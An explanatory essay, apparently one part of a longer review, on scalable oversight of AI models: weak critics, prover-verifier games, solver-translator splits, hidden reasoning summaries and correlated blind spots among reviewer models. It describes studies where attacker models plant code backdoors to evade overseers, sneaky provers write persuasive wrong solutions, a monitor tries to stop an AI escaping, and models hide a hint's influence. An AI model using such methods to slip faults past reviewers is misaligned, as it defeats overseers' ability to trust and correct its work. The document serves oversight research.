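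The trained critics raised the share of problems that six agents solved on a checked version of SWE-bench by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic raised the score of the agent Qwen3-32B only from 8.8% to 10.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to 26.8%, at more than five times the cost of running the agent alone.

The small critics had learned from Claude Opus 4.6, so they were weak models with some of a strong model's judgement. After the first stage of training, 29% of a small critic's advice was both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude's. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the smaller critic further to prefer correct, clear advice, which improved the results for all six agents.

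*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), by Jin, Li and colleagues, asks even less of the critic. A strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model doesn't have to know the solution, and a remark such as "you haven't checked the boundary case" may be enough. The scores on the first attempt were:

| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak critique and revision |
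|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.51% | 51.99% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 61.61% | 72.11% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.67% | 75.00% |

The weak model in the mathematics test solved only 40% of the problems by itself, but its comments seem to have helped a model that solved 72%. The improvement was only two more correct answers on 60 problems. The gain on GPQA is also small, and only the gain on IFEval is large.

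Even there, the critiques may not account for most of the gain, because the strong model alone never got to revise its answer. Jin and colleagues also tried critiques that had earlier led the model from a right answer to a wrong one. With 16 attempts at each IFEval problem, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of problems alone, 90.8% with ordinary weak critiques and 88.0% with the harmful ones. The harmful critiques helped nearly as much as the ordinary ones, so much of the benefit probably comes from revising. On GPQA, however, the harmful critiques removed the gain entirely (83.3%, compared with 83.8% alone and 90.4% with ordinary critiques), so the content of the criticism did matter there. Testing the strong model when it revises without any critique, or after criticising itself, would show how much the weak critic adds.

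Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on useful critiques, keeping a critique only if the revised answer was correct. This filter requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used for work that nobody can check.

Both experiments measure whether a critic improves the work of a producer that was presumably trying to do well. An overseer who distrusts the producer instead needs a critic that exposes faults the producer would deliberately leave in. A deceptive model could accept every comment about variable names and still leave the double charge in place.

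### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied producers that do try to get past the overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to defend it. In the game closest to code review, the attacker takes a working Python program and adds a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular input triggers. The attacker wins if the program still passes its original tests, the backdoor works, and the overseer doesn't flag the code.

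The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess. Each model got one score as an attacker, E_A, and another as an overseer, E_O. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400))

The overseer's chance of winning is 50% when the scores are equal and 1/11, or about 9%, when the attacker is 400 points ahead. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general ability, taken from a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. General ability alone doesn't determine the result, because a game may favour one side, and extra ability may help one side more than the other.

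From the fitted trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the attacker's general score was 400 points higher:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate (a judge picks the right side of an argument) | 51.7% |
| Mafia (players identify a hidden opponent) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames (a monitor stops an AI from escaping, in a story) | 9.4% |

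A judge who picks a side at random in Debate already succeeds 50% of the time, which helps explain why Debate looks much safer than the other three games. In all four games, success rates fall further as the gap widens.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than overseeing a much stronger model directly, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). In the backdoor game, the best number of steps was never more than a few, and a single step worked best when the capability gap was large.

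The 10% for backdoors is a rough projection because it assumes that the fitted trends continue without levelling off. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better, and those gains must stop once nearly all the backdoors work.

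Other features of the experiment made the overseer's job easier than it would be in practice. The backdoors were in short programs and were often obvious to people, and the attackers were ordinary models playing that role. A capable model trying to hide a fault could spread it over several files, or make it look like the honest mistake in the payment patch. If the only critic available is much weaker than an untrusted producer, the overseer should follow up the critic's objections but shouldn't accept the work just because the critic raises none.

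## Can one model solve the problem and another write the explanation?

A weak checker is more likely to judge a strong producer's work correctly if it can follow every step. A developer can train the producer to write for such a checker, or leave the producer unchanged and train a second model, a *translator*, to rewrite its solutions so that the checker can follow them. Researchers have tried both approaches on school arithmetic, where they know all the answers.

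### Training the producer to show its work

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school word problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions got longer because it solved each question in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate on the trained model's, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

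To keep the solutions readable, the researchers used a *prover-verifier game*, which has three roles:

- The *helpful prover* tries to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts.
- The *sneaky prover* tries to write an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts.
- The *verifier*, a much smaller model, scores how likely a solution is to be correct.

The two provers are the same model with different prompts. The sneaky one writes misleading solutions to train the verifier to be harder to fool.

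Kirchner and colleagues want the verifier to accept good solutions and reject bad ones, and they split this aim into two properties. Let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution to a problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 to 1. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- *Completeness*: the helpful prover always gets the answer right and the verifier always accepts it. For every x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
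- *Soundness*: no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. For every such prover s and every x, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The game needs both properties because a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Kirchner and colleagues proved that both hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a way of scoring, the provers respond as well as they can, and no player gains by changing strategy. The proof allows a prover to be any function from problems to solutions, which a real model isn't, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. In practice, the researchers looked for approximate versions of both properties.

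The definitions don't require anyone to read the argument. A verifier that already knew every answer could satisfy soundness by looking only at the last line. The game is useful only when the verifier is too weak to solve the problems without the argument's help.

Training went in rounds. A verifier first learned from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and then the prover trained against it in both its helpful and sneaky roles. The next round started with a fresh verifier and prover, but the new verifier also learned from the latest prover's solutions. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones.

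The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 / 400 = 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons, and arrived at $100 each. The division is wrong, but every later step follows correctly from it.

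The researchers then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors. As training progressed, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's and correct much more often. This result surprised the researchers, and it is good evidence that a model can learn to write for people by practising on a small verifier. They also reported that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but that evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

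The method worked with verifiers trained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the computing power used to train the prover. With a verifier at 1/10,000, the prover produced nonsense, such as a solution that gave a father's age in dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers hadn't tuned the method for each size, so better settings might help.

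Differences in style between the helpful and sneaky provers can also make the training less effective, because the verifier can learn to recognise the style instead of checking the solution. By the end of the first round, a very small model could tell the two provers apart with an AUROC close to 1. With the reward that worked best, this fell to about 0.5 by the last round. With another reward, which put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier, the provers stayed easy to tell apart and the verifier didn't improve consistently.

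### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. At these rates, an overseer who insists on readable solutions gives up a quarter of the correct answers.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write legibly, because they used one text as both the model's working and its proof. A model may need to try several approaches and abandon some of them, which makes the text harder to follow. They suggested that one model could reason freely and a second could turn the result into a readable justification. Leaving the reasoning alone might also be safer, since training a model to make its reasoning look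 good could teach it to hide its intentions.

### Splitting the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built a system in which one model solves the problem and another explains the solution. They trained the solver only to get the right answers, then froze it. A translator receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a small verifier. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it must argue for a wrong one. In the sneaky role, it is told the true answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

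Let τ be the faithful translation and τ′ the sneaky one. Leaving the problem x out of the notation, the verifier maximises

R_V = −½ × average of [ l(v(τ), correct(τ)) + l(v(τ′), correct(τ′)) ]

and the translator maximises

R_T = ½ × average of [ r(v(τ), same(τ)) + r(v(τ′), 1 − correct(τ′)) ]

The penalty l is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth, so the verifier does best by scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The value of same(τ) is 1 if the translation ends with the solver's answer and 0 otherwise. The reward r is always higher for a text that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among texts that fit, it rises with the verifier's score.

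Kim and Lee proved that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the system is complete and sound. Their less demanding version of completeness requires the verifier to accept every translation with a right answer, but it doesn't require every answer to be right, because the solver will sometimes fail.

When the solver fails, the theorem's reward function still rewards the faithful translator for a higher score, so the translator has an incentive to argue for the wrong answer as persuasively as it can. Kim and Lee acknowledge in the proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. This does no harm in the theorem, which assumes that a perfect verifier is available, but a small model will sometimes accept a persuasive translation of a wrong answer. Kim and Lee used a different reward for the actual training.

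### One problem through the rewards

One of their problems shows how this reward works. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? It lent 126 today, so the answer is 168.

Suppose the faithful translator writes four drafts, as in Kim and Lee's work, and the verifier gives two of them an 88% chance of being correct and the other two 50% (these scores are invented). The method converts the scores to log-odds of 2 and 0, then rescales them to +1 and −1 so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or has a scaled score of 0 or less. Any other draft gets its scaled score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong.

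| Draft | Scaled score | Reward if the solver answered 168 | Reward if the solver answered 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies, adds, answers 168 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Rambles, answers 168 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Multiplies clearly, answers 126 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Rambles, answers 126 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

If the solver was right, only a clear and correct draft earns a positive reward. If it was wrong, the translator loses 1 point for a convincing translation of its answer, which would have been the best choice under the theorem's reward. An unconvincing translation always loses more, because a scaled score can't exceed about 1.7 with four drafts. The smallest penalty goes to a draft that scores just above average. The reward therefore discourages a very persuasive defence of an error, but it gives the translator little reason to make the error obvious.

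The sneaky translator gets the scaled score for any above-average draft that doesn't answer 168, and −2 for everything else.

Kim and Lee also print what the translators wrote for this problem after eight rounds. The faithful one wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky one wrote the same two steps but gave the answer 126. The solver's text included the sum 42 + 126 = 168, so the faithful translation was shorter but left out the step a checker most needs. This is one example, and Kim and Lee don't report how often translations left out such a step.

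### What the results establish

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, a difference of about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover that did both jobs, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs, got only 22.3% right, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model.

The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt tells the translator which answer to end with, so it mostly has to copy a number to keep the accuracy the same. The harder question is whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee found that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They also judged that the faithful translations generally became shorter and better structured during training, but they didn't test the translations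 on people.

The comparison with 22.3% is also weak. Kirchner and colleagues saw a drop of about 20 percentage points with models from the GPT-4 family, while Kim and Lee saw a drop of almost 35 with Llama-2-7B and a somewhat different training method. Kim and Lee suggest that the undivided prover may also have done worse because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. The translator, by contrast, started from a finished solution. In a fairer test, the single model would reason freely and then write a separate proof. The developer would reward each text separately, much as developers do with confessions. If that model did as well as the pair, one model would be enough, provided it wrote the two texts separately.

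Both methods also need training problems with known answers, but overseers most need help with work that nobody can check. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many checkable subjects would also write clearly about other subjects, but they trained on only one set of problems.

### When the translation is a new argument

Kim and Lee call a translation *faithful* if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution. The translator is also prompted to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. Suppose the solver had written 42 × 3 = 136 and then 42 + 136 = 168, two mistakes that cancel out. A translator that wrote 42 × 3 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168 would earn full marks, and the overseer would never learn that the solver had reached the right answer by luck.

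Whether a new proof can replace the original depends on what the overseer wants to know. For a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, a new, valid proof is as good as the original, or better if it is easier to read. As Kirchner and colleagues point out, a reader can check a legible solution while ignoring how the model reached it. But the mathematician can't use the new proof to judge whether the model that solved the problem reasons well or can be trusted on the next one.

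Code is different because the original is what will run. If a translator describes a payment patch that sends the same reference number with every retry, but the original patch doesn't, the description may be clear and the design sound, but customers will still pay twice. A translator can safely improve code only if the overseer deploys the improved version.

A checker that sees only the answer misses all of this, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out. The study therefore tests whether monitors can detect an error in a piece of reasoning and find where it first occurs.

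### Products that summarise hidden reasoning

Some widely used products already have a second model summarize the first one's reasoning. When Claude reasons before answering, users can see only a summary, and no setting returns the original. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that a different model writes the summary and that the reasoning model never receives the summary. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not reveal the original either, because several newer Claude models may refuse.

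The same guide describes an arrangement closer to self-explanation. Some Claude models write the user a short note between steps of a long task, describing what they have found and what they will do next. Even then, the user receives only a summary of the note.

OpenAI also keeps the original reasoning hidden and offers developers "summarizers" with different levels of detail. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. According to the summary, the model considered adding a hint of the city's charm but decided to be brief. A developer who receives only the summary and the answer ("The capital of France is Paris.") can't tell whether the summary is accurate.

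The companies give safety reasons for this arrangement. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see only summaries of the reasoning "for safety". The published tests of the summarisers also focus on safety. OpenAI's *deep research system card* reports that a version of o3-mini with its own prompt summarises the reasoning of deep research, a ChatGPT feature, and that OpenAI tested it for disallowed content. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that the summariser scored 0.95 for avoiding content that breaks its policies. A summary could pass these tests even if it described reasoning that never took place.

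In one small outside comparison, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summary, and that in 9 of 18 mathematics problems the reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that presented only the derivation would mislead readers about how the model reached the answer. The study also found signs that a weaker model had written the summaries, which is a problem if that model can't follow the reasoning.

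If the original reasoning is lost, the user may not learn what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open models questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer didn't mention it. For two of the models, the figure was above 90%. The reverse, an answer that mentioned the hint's influence when the reasoning didn't, happened in only 0.5% of cases. A good summary of the reasoning would include this influence, but a summariser that treats the hint as a minor detail would leave it out, and the user couldn't tell that it was missing.

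### Testing whether an explanation matches the work

A separate explainer can misunderstand the work and still write fluently about it. For example, it may recognise a common kind of patch and describe how such patches usually work, giving the reader a plausible account of something the producer didn't make. A more polished account isn't necessarily more accurate. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared methods of getting models to summarise documents, and found that those whose summaries most resembled the reference summaries tended to score lower for factual accuracy (a correlation of −0.685). Both scores came from automatic measures, so the result may reflect flaws in the scoring as well as in the summaries.

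People still seem to be better than models at writing summaries that are faithful to the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries won an average of 68% of faithfulness comparisons with five models. When the models first had to list the main claims and the evidence for each, the figure fell to 65%. An overseer could ask an explainer for the same kind of list, which would also make the explanation easier to check. But these were summaries of documents, and a person who can't read a 600-line patch can't summarize it better than a model can.

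An overseer can test an explanation by giving it to another model, without the original patch, and asking that model to write the code. Suppose the explanation incorrectly describes every retry as sending the same reference number. When a reply is lost, the rebuilt patch will charge the customer once and the original will charge twice, so a test that runs both will reveal the difference.

A successful rebuild proves less, because any competent model can get 168 from the library problem alone, so an explanation could be empty and still pass. The overseer should also ask for a version built from the original request without the explanation, to see how much the explanation adds. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's attempt to recover agents' actions from their reports was a simple rebuilding test, and the reports did badly. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) includes a prompt for summarising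 a step of reasoning so that a reader could reconstruct it, and another for expanding the summary again. The study used them to revise a model's reasoning in the hope of getting more correct answers, but a developer could use similar prompts and compare the expanded version with the original.

Testing whether a reader can use the explanation to predict what the patch does often takes less work. The overseer asks the reader how many charges a customer will see if the reply is lost, then runs the patch to check the answer. Mayne, Karvonen and their colleagues used this kind of test on predictions of a model's behavior, so their results don't show how well it works for code. The test also depends on the questions, because an explanation can pass without mentioning the double charge if nobody asks about a lost reply.

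The overseer can also change the work and see whether the explanation changes with it. The planted-error test by Smyth and colleagues came close to this. A developer could test a translator this way by giving it the solution to the library problem with the two mistakes that cancel out. If the translation contains 42 × 3 = 126 and doesn't mention a correction, the translator has repaired the solution without telling the reader.

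## Do two different models miss the same mistakes?

Asking another model to review or explain the payment patch helps only if that model notices something the producer missed. If both models miss the same kind of mistake, such as a bug that charges customers twice, they have a *shared blind spot*, and the overseer gets two approvals of a faulty patch.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a theoretical preprint, defines a shared blind spot as a group of tasks on which the producer errs unusually often and the checker accepts wrong work unusually often, while both do well elsewhere. On such tasks, the checker's approval is very weak evidence that the work is sound. For example, if a checker accepts every sound patch but also 99% of faulty ones, its approval raises the odds that a patch is sound by only about 1%.

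### Where shared blind spots come from

One reason two models may miss the same mistake is that they learned from the same training data. Competing developers train their models on much of the same public code. If most public examples of retry code create a new reference number for each attempt, models from different developers may learn to treat this as normal.

Developers also train their models in similar ways. If two companies both reward their coding models for passing tests that rarely simulate a lost reply, neither model has had much training in handling one.

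Two models may also miss the same mistakes because one learned from the other's output. Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics that learned from Claude Opus 4.6, so the critics may have inherited some of its oversights. They would probably be less useful for reviewing Opus's work than for reviewing another model's.

Finally, some mistakes are hard for everyone to spot. The double charge depends on what another company's system does after the payment service has stopped waiting for it. Two unrelated models could both miss this, as could an experienced engineer, so using a different model may not help.

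The overseer can add to the problem by giving both models the same instructions. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* lists shared prompts, along with shared data and architectures, among the reasons models acting as judges aren't independent. If the overseer asks both models only whether the patch passes its tests, both may fail to check for anything else.

### How much a second reviewer adds

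Suppose the producer reviews its own work and misses a share m₁ of the serious flaws, and a second reviewer misses a share m₂. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, knowing that one reviewer missed a flaw says nothing about whether the other did. If ρ is 1, the two reviewers miss exactly the same flaws.

In the examples below, the producer's self-review misses 40% of flaws. All the miss rates and correlations are assumed.

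| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the producer | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 40% | 0 | 16% |
| Equally good, similar blind spots | 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Weaker, mostly different blind spots | 55% | 0.1 | 24% |

For the reviewer with similar blind spots, m₁m₂ is 0.16 and the square root is 0.24, so the total is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28.

The weaker reviewer finds fewer flaws overall, but more of those the producer missed. The producer misses 40 of 100 flaws, of which the weaker reviewer catches about 16 and the stronger one 12. The weaker reviewer loses this advantage if it misses more than about 64% of all flaws, or if the correlation between its misses and the producer's rises above about 0.25.

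The correlation also affects how much the overseer can trust approval from both reviewers. Suppose one patch in five has a serious flaw and neither reviewer ever rejects a sound patch. If the reviewers miss flaws independently and at the same rate, 3.8% of the patches that both approve are faulty. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 6.5%.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

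Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

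The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. If one model gives 90% to option A and 10% to B, and the other gives 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Two models that find the same questions easy will also score above 0, so CAPA doesn't measure only shared mistakes.

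Models also gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this when they had nine models mark written answers by 39 models without an answer key, and the pattern held even after they adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

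Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Their study covered over 350 models:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

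Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but on HELM only by about 2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues estimated that accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An overseer who replaces one leading model with another company's may therefore get less variety than expected. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

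Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of the options in a physics question is the result you get by forgetting to square a number, models with quite different training may all choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer to each question.

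Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong on a question, the best models will all give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. More accurate models have fewer real errors, so these false errors would make up more of their total. This could partly explain why the figures rise with accuracy.

### What the 2026 studies add

More recent studies have also found substantial correlations on several kinds of task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Leading models made fewer errors than open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but shared more of the errors they did make. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so changing companies made no clear difference. Models shared fewer errors across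 the leading and open-weight groups than within them, though the experiment couldn't establish why. This offers some support for choosing a weaker but different reviewer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasters wrong in the same direction, so this figure doesn't show that the models reason alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The error correlation was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Errors weren't noticeably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. Doubtful entries in the answer key explained little of the shared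 error.

Results for code are somewhat more encouraging. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the versions vote on each output, so the others can outvote a faulty version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) replaced the teams with AI agents and found that combining versions improved reliability on average. Voting can't correct a fault that most versions share, so the agents' faults must have differed at least in part.

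An overseer choosing between a fresh copy of the producer and a different model needs to know the error correlation for both. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. If these figures applied to the payment patch, a fresh copy that missed 40% of flaws would leave 35% unnoticed by both reviewers, while a different model that missed 55% would leave 32%. The different model would still be the better choice, but by a smaller margin than in the earlier example. However, Chen measured wrong answers to test questions, which may not correlate the way missed flaws in a review do, and later found grading errors in the study's data.

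### When one model reviews another's work

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews directly. The experiment reused the 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors from Song's earlier study of fresh contexts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, and Song compared its reviews from that study with new ones by three outside models, in 900 review sessions altogether. Some reviewers saw the original request and others saw only the finished work:

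| Reviewer in a fresh context | F1 with the original request | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (a lightweight model) | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but not significantly higher than Claude in a fresh context without the request. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the two. The lightweight model had no advantage over Claude.

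Withholding the request raised the scores of both Gemini models but not of GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer who can't check the work against a list of requirements has to examine it on its own merits. But Song didn't test whether these changes could be due to chance, and the gain for the lightweight model fell from 3.0 points to 0.9 when failed sessions counted as reviews that found nothing. The evidence is too weak to justify routinely hiding the request, which a reviewer may need to recognise that the user asked for an unusual design.

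The reviewers found partly different errors. In the first run without the request, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. The counts give a correlation of roughly 0.31 between their misses.

Together, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude, a statistically significant difference. However, GPT-5.4's review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Two GPT-5.4 reviews are a better comparison. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, they found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, which wasn't a significant difference.

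The results also depended on the kind of work. On code, Claude had the highest F1, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in the code but raised more false alarms. On tutorials, every outside reviewer beat Claude, and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% to Claude's 24.5%. Song suggests that Claude understands its own programming patterns better than an outsider does. Another possible explanation is that some of GPT-5.4's false alarms were real bugs, since the scoring counted any flaw that wasn't planted as a false alarm.

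Overseers should also watch for false alarms caused by gaps in an outside reviewer's knowledge. About 9% of outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to have this cause, and most of those claimed that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist. An older model could easily make this mistake when reviewing a patch that uses a new payment library.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who admits serious problems with the data. The records of Claude's reviews contain no original model output. The scoring program compared reviews with descriptions in Korean, so it may have given too little credit to Claude's reviews in English. It could also credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was in. It may have seen the answer files, although none of its reviews mentioned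 them.

This experiment is also limited as a test of shared blind spots. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors itself and recorded the correct version of each, so it could recognise these mistakes in at least some circumstances. The double charge is a different kind of mistake if the producer never understood that a payment can succeed even when the reply is lost. A different model might be most useful for mistakes like that, but testing this would require errors that Claude made unintentionally and someone else found.

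### When a whole panel misses the same flaw

An overseer who doesn't trust two reviewers can add more. But Chen proved that for three or more models, the average correlation between pairs isn't enough to estimate how often they will all miss a flaw. Panels can have the same individual error rates and the same correlation between every pair, yet differ in how often all their models miss a flaw.

Take two panels of three reviewers, each checking patches with 100 flaws. Every reviewer misses 40 flaws and every pair misses 28 in common, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5:

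| Flaws out of 100 | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three | 28 | 16 |
| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 36 |
| Missed by exactly one | 36 | 0 |
| Caught by all three | 36 | 48 |

In panel A, the third reviewer catches none of the flaws that the other two miss. In panel B, it catches 12 of the 28. An overseer who knows only the miss rates and the correlations can't tell which panel they have. To find out, they have to test the reviewers on work whose flaws they already know and count the flaws that all three miss.

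Grading errors can inflate counts of shared failures. In June 2026, Chen reported that all 67 models in the study had failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. In September, an audit described on Chen's page *CO · FAILURE* (2026) found that none of these was a real shared failure. Sixteen were grading defects, such as reference answers that no response could match, and the other was a truncated answer. After the corrections, every problem on the mathematics, science and competition-code tests in the audit was solved by at least one model. The proof still holds, but a blind spot shared by all 67 models seems to be rare on such tests. This finding is less reassuring for an overseer who has only three reviewers, or whose work is unlike a standard test question.

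Judges on smaller panels can all be wrong on the same item much more often than they would be if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. Some of those items might have had wrong or debatable reference labels.

The title comes from a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

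effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. The formula describes how much averaging the judges' scores reduces random error. It uses pairwise correlations, so we can't use it to calculate how often the entire panel will be wrong.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding judges helps with some errors and not others. They split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Suppose the payment patch deserves 4 out of 10, but its tidy tests lead three judges to add 3 points each. Their individual errors are +1, 0 and −1, so they give scores of 8, 7 and 6. Averaging removes the individual errors, but the result is 7, which is still 3 points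 too high, and adding more judges with the same weakness wouldn't correct it.

The overseer also can't detect the shared error from the judges' disagreement. Judges with no shared error could give the same scores of 8, 7 and 6 to a patch that deserved 7. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't distinguish these cases without a further assumption. Selecting the highest-scoring of many drafts can make the problem worse, because it favours drafts that benefit most from the shared error.

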